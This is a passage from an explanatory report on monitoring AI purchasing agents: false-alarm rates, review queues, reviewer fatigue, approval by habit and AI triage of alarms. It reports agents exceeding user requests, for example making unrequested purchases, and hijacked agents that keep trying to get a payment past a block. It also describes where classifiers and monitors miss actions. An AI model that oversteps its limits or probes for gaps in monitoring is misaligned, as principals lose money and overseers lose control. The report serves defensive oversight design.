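If this rule were applied mechanically, a thief who knew that doubtful payments go through after an hour could easily exploit it by sending them at 3 a.m. Refusing is the safer default for irreversible payments, with exceptions for small amounts to established sellers. An operator could still let payments go through automatically after the time limit where refusing them would do serious harm, for instance if the agent is paying to keep a medical service running.

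Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict. When the agent works unattended and reaches the limit on repeated blocks, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended the run at that point, but according to its current documentation, the software now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. This makes sense for a coding agent with other parts of its task to finish. But a purchasing agent that has just had three payments refused could keep looking for one that gets through, so it would be safer to suspend its spending and let it continue with work that costs nothing.

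If the first reviewer doesn't reply, the system should try a second before it refuses the payment. For a quote that is valid for 30 minutes, the system could give the bookkeeper 10 minutes, then the owner another 10, and refuse the payment after 25 if neither has replied. It should record the result as "no decision", because a false report that a reviewer refused could mislead the agent and later reviewers. Claude Code similarly shows one message when its classifier judges an action unsafe and another when the classifier can't assess it.

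A late approval can also cause problems. If the owner approves the payment after 40 minutes, the quote has expired, the price may have changed, and the agent may have bought the report elsewhere. The system should therefore check the price, the payee and the remaining budget again before the wallet signs, and ask for a new approval if any of the approved details have changed.

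## How do false alarms, speed and reviewers' workload trade off?

A detector that flags more payments catches more bad ones, but it also holds up more legitimate purchases and gives reviewers more to read. If the reviewers fall behind, flagged payments wait longer, and a hijacked agent that the system hasn't stopped keeps spending.

### Rare fraud means mostly false alarms

Suppose a payment company handles a million agent transactions a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are bad. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it performs better overall than the agent-payment detectors described earlier. It flags 900 bad transactions and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only 8.3% of its 10,890 alarms are correct. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 900 hours, a day's work for more than 110 people.

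| Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms a day | Share that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 908 |
| 100% | 1% | 10,990 | 9.1% | 916 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 158 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | 83 |

Legitimate transactions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so catching every bad transaction would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would remove more than four-fifths of the reviewers' work.

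Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is forgetting how rare something is when judging evidence of it. In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions leave ten records each. Even if the software flags all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 innocent ones, a third of its alarms are false. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists this problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because there are too many alarms.

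Having a person check every transaction would take far more work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes that a person verify agents' financial transactions before they affect systems outside a controlled market. If all million transactions affected outside systems, checking them at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 people.

### What a larger review budget buys

An operator can choose how many false alarms to accept. Srivastava and Paul refitted the detectors in Agentic Commerce Bench to four review budgets and measured recall at each. The table applies their recall figures to an imaginary 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, and assumes the detectors use the whole budget.

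| Review budget | Recall | Bad sessions caught | Legitimate sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 26 | 99 | 21% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 44 | 495 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 44 | 990 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 69 | 1,980 | 3% |

With the smallest budget, reviewers open about five cases for each bad session they find. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% adds 23 cases for each extra bad session they find, and raising it from 10% to 20% adds 41. Assuming a review costs $1 and reviewers never make mistakes, the 5% budget is worth choosing over the 1% budget only if an average bad session would cost more than $23.

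Raising the budget from 5% to 10% caught no more fraud. This may be because the detectors produce only a few distinct scores, so a larger budget doesn't always allow a threshold low enough to catch more. The recall figures also combine all the kinds of fraud in the benchmark, some of which are almost always caught and others almost never, so an operator facing a different mixture would get different results.

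False alarms add up when several detectors can each raise an alarm. The seven detectors described earlier each flagged 10% of clean traffic, but together they flagged 47%. To keep the total at 10%, seven independent detectors could each flag only about 1.5%. An operator who adds a fraud tool should therefore expect more reviews unless they set the existing ones to flag less.

### When monitoring costs more than the payments

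A $1 review costs far more than the median payment of $0.007 in Srivastava and Paul's production data. Running their whole system on the test traffic, including reviews, would cost about $130 to protect $18 of payments (the paper also gives the total as $138). Even at 10 cents a review, the total would be $24, which is still more than the value of the payments. The figures imply that about $12 would remain if reviews were free.

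Larger payments make much more difference:

| Median payment | Cost per dollar of payments protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | $7.20 |
| $0.05 | $1.20 |
| $0.50 | $0.30 |
| $5 | $0.22 |
| $500 | $0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05, where monitoring costs as much as the payments themselves. This definition is generous, because a detector is worth running only if it costs less than the losses it prevents, and those are usually a small part of the total paid.

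For payments of several dollars, reviews add almost nothing to the cost, and most of the loss comes from fraud that the detectors missed. Few businesses could afford to lose 21 cents on every dollar, but this figure comes from a test in which 646 of 3,000 sessions contained an attack. Attacks should be much rarer in real traffic, so losses from missed fraud should be much lower. The table is therefore stronger evidence that reviewing tiny payments is uneconomical than that monitoring larger ones costs a fifth of their value.

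### How much a fast agent can lose during a review

Suppose a hijacked agent makes ten $5 payments a second, and none of them can be reversed.

| Time until the agent stops | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 | $5 |
| 1 second | 10 | $50 |
| 1 minute | 600 | $3,000 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | $30,000 |

A fixed rule or a set of boosted trees can respond within the first of these times, and a language model within the second. Even a fast reviewer, who answers in ten minutes, is far too late for this agent, so the system has to stop the agent before asking the reviewer.

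The faster an agent can spend, the less evidence is needed to justify stopping it automatically. As with a single payment, the system should stop the agent while it waits for a reviewer if the probability of a hijack is above *B* / (*L* + *B*). *L* is what a hijacked agent would spend during the wait, and *B* is the cost of stopping a legitimate agent for that long. If *L* is $30,000 and *B* is $100, the system should stop the agent when the probability exceeds about 0.3%. For an agent that makes one $5 payment an hour, *L* over a ten-minute wait is about $0.83. If stopping that agent costs $1, the threshold is about 55%.

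A quick check may also raise more false alarms than a slow one. Anthropic published separate figures for the two stages of its classifier for Claude Code, the coding agent from the previous section. The first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
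| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released some actions that the fast stage had rightly stopped. A payment system that holds doubtful payments for a slower check could therefore keep holding large ones even if the slower check clears them.

Even a 0.4% false-positive rate is too high for one reviewer to handle when an agent makes ten payments a second. At that speed, an honest agent would trigger 2.4 false alarms a minute. If each alarm took five minutes to review, they would keep twelve reviewers busy.

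### Why a nearly full queue is slow

A reviewer who has time for twelve cases an hour can't promptly handle twelve cases an hour, because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest queue model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, shows the effect. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a single reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around an average. Then

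average wait = average review time × load / (1 − load),

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. With five-minute reviews, the model gives:

| Load | Cases an hour | Average wait before the review starts | Cases still waiting after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 20 minutes | 24% |
| 90% | 10.8 | 45 minutes | 49% |
| 95% | 11.4 | 95 minutes | 70% |

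Adding fewer than two cases an hour raises the average wait from 20 minutes to 95. If sellers' quotes are valid for half an hour, the longer wait means that most expire before the reviewer opens the case. A slightly more sensitive detector could therefore make the firm lose many legitimate purchases.

Adding a second reviewer to the busiest queue in the table would cut the average wait from 95 minutes to about a minute and a half, but each reviewer would then be idle for more than half the day. If a manager sees this idle time as waste and eliminates it, the long waits will return.

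The firm can instead have urgent cases reviewed first. Suppose a fifth of the cases are urgent and the load is 95%. If the reviewer finishes each review before starting another and always takes urgent cases next, those cases wait about six minutes on average and the others wait 117 minutes. This helps only if the system can identify urgent cases, for example from the size of the payment, the agent's speed and the expiry of the quote.

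Real queues are often worse than the model predicts, because alarms come in bursts. When a registry raises its prices, every agent that buys from it may trigger an alarm in the same hour. Grouping these alarms into one case saves the reviewer from answering the same question dozens of times.

### Do false alarms make reviewers less accurate?

Axelsson expected that staff would stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false, but relied on research from power stations and factories because nobody had tested this in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested it with 51 volunteers, recruited partly from university security courses. They judged alarms about users who seemed to log in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and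 43 false.

The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, but both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. The share of true alarms that the volunteers caught didn't differ significantly between the groups. Median precision was 33% in the group with more false alarms, compared with 80% in the other, mainly because there were fewer true alarms to find. Based on the averages, the group with more false alarms wrongly passed on about 23% of its false alarms, compared with 28% in the other group.

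The experiment gives good evidence that false alarms slow people down, but little evidence that they make people careless. However, each session lasted less than an hour, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. An earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock, which the paper cites, found that people missed more malicious emails when 99% of the emails were harmless. At the payment company, 92% of alarms are false, which is between the levels tested in these two studies.

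Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what would happen if reviewers did tire. In the simulation, a reviewer is perfect for the first *C* cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* at 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th case and 20% from the 65th. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents:

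| Cases before the reviewer tires | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer cases is safer here because it saves the reviewer's attention for the riskier ones. But this result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult, so we can't infer from them the best share of ordinary payments to send for review.

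Extra review can let more fraud through even if reviewers don't get tired. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an analyst who judges 90% of attacks correctly. When the analyst can review all alarms instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97% to 89%, because any true alarm may now be dismissed by mistake.

### Approval by habit

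Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier article. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. In the experiment described in the previous section, testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence of carelessness.

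Many users also avoid the prompts. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. A principal who is tired of confirming purchases can similarly avoid prompts by raising the wallet's limit.

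People aren't necessarily more careful when they get fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond the user's request, including two purchases: $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

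One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model hadn't approved. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money.

| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about the two purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18 | 60% | 34% |
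| AI model decides first | 10 | 54% | 44% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 61% |

The people with standing rules saw far fewer prompts than those asked to approve everything, but they also blocked less. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually approved when asked. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel already protected, but the study doesn't establish why.

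The participants weren't risking real money, and some joined the third group without random assignment, so the exact differences between the groups are uncertain. The result is still evidence against assuming that people will give the next prompt the attention they saved on the last one. For purchases, a flat ban or a low spending limit protects the principal without relying on anyone's attention.

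*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks before they tire and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. In the registry example, the colleague who wants the $38 report shouldn't release the payment. Small firms may struggle to follow either suggestion if the bookkeeper is the only reviewer.

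### AI as the first reviewer

An AI agent can triage alarms by examining each one first, closing those that look harmless and passing the rest to a person. The best recent tests of this come from computer security, where analysts have long had too many alarms.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested such an agent on 794 alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the true ones and correctly closed 73.4% of the false ones. If it did equally well on the payment company's 10,890 alarms, people would have about 3,500 left to review, a quarter of them true. Review time would fall from about 900 hours a day to 300, and the agent would close only 26 of the 900 true alarms. Payments may be harder to judge, though, because another company often holds the evidence that would clear them.

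Other results are much worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an AI investigator on 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from an attack. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alarms, and the worst missed 70%.

The investigators often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alarms. A payment investigator could make the same mistake by clearing a seller that opened yesterday because it has no complaints. Asking the AI to check its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

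Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge demands stronger evidence for closing an alarm than for passing it on. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alarms. It detected attacks better than the simpler designs but made more work for people, sending them 18.4% of all alarms, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for those designs.

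This test was easier than it sounds, because two kinds of web-server error accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. A rule that escalated both kinds and closed everything else would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alarms, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known to write that rule without already knowing which alarms were attacks, but such a regular pattern means that AIDA's score may not carry over to more varied attacks. The simpler designs' failures are more informative, since they missed so many attack alarms despite the pattern.

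Reviewers can also adopt the errors of an AI triage tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails each. Some saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation, and others worked without them. Because the AI had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono planted wrong verdicts with plausible explanations.

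| The AI's planted mistake | Analysts who also got it wrong, with the AI's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Calling a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |

The analysts questioned emails the AI had flagged about as much as they would have without the AI, but they missed more bad emails when the AI had cleared them. If a payment triage agent cleared 90 bad payments, reviewers with these error rates would catch about 75 without seeing its verdict and about 49 after seeing it. A firm that wants a second opinion on payments the AI has cleared should therefore hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

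In Bono's trial, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they no longer had to read the emails that the AI labelled harmless. The gain was 3.1 times when the AI was less accurate and more of the emails were malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the product. The gain also depends on letting the AI close cases without human review, so the firm bears any losses from the malicious emails it misses.

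### What each way out gives up

| Approach | Main benefit | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Better signals | fewer false alarms | some privacy, and time to collect the evidence |
| Cheap, reversible responses | fewer reviews | some honest purchases, or the principal's time |
| Sampling | a fixed workload | most single frauds |
| Reviewing agents | one case instead of hundreds | fraud spread thinly over many agents |
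| Lower limits | a cap on losses, however slow the review | large or urgent legitimate orders |

**Better signals** are the only approach that can reduce both false alarms and missed fraud. Some of these signals are already in the alarms themselves. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked security alarms by five features, including how many other alarms the same computer or user had triggered recently, how varied they were and how rare that kind of alarm was. Across eight datasets, this method ranked a randomly chosen true alarm above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranking by severity alone.

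The method needs no training data and very little computing, so an operator could try it on agents. An unfamiliar payee, a failed price check and a burst of spending within an hour would rank above three alarms of the same kind. But even a good ranking doesn't add reviewers, and a single theft that sets off few alarms may be at the bottom of the list. The most informative signals, such as the principal's conversation with the agent, also reveal the most about the principal.

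**Minor, reversible responses** let the system act without a review. Anthropic notes that its coding agent usually needs only one retry after a false block. Similarly, a purchasing agent could try another approved seller, if there is one. Asking the principal to confirm also takes the payment company little effort, but it moves the work to someone who may approve by habit. If principals approved bad payments as often as Yan's first group approved the two unrequested purchases, about 300 of the 900 flagged bad payments would go through.

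**Sampling** suits small frauds that repeat. If the company reviews a random tenth of its alarms, the work falls to about 91 hours a day, but reviewers see only 90 of the 900 bad payments. A seller who triggers 50 alarms would almost certainly have at least one reviewed, while a thief who triggers one has a 90% chance of escaping review. A random sample of alarms also gives an unbiased estimate of precision. Estimating how many bad payments the detector misses is much harder, because only about one in 9,900 unflagged payments is bad and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

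**Reviewing agents** works if the bad payments come from a few of them. Suppose the million payments come from 1,000 agents making 1,000 each, and five hijacked agents make 200 bad payments each. Each hijacked agent triggers about 188 alarms a day and each honest one about 10, so the five stand out. If a dishonest seller instead cheats every agent into making one bad payment, each agent has about 11 alarms and none looks unusual. Grouping the alarms by seller would reveal this fraud. Uetz and colleagues add that an analyst who sees a high score for a user or computer must still work out which alarms caused it, so one agent-level case may take much longer than five minutes. The agent keeps making payments during the review unless the system has already slowed or stopped it.

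**Lower limits** protect the firm even when the detector fails, but they can also stop honest agents. An honest agent that makes ten $5 payments a second would reach a $200 limit in four seconds, so it needs a higher limit and a fast automatic check. The registry agent, which spends perhaps $40 a week, could work under a tight limit with few interruptions. Each exception that needs an owner's approval adds another prompt, and the limit protects very little if the owner always approves.
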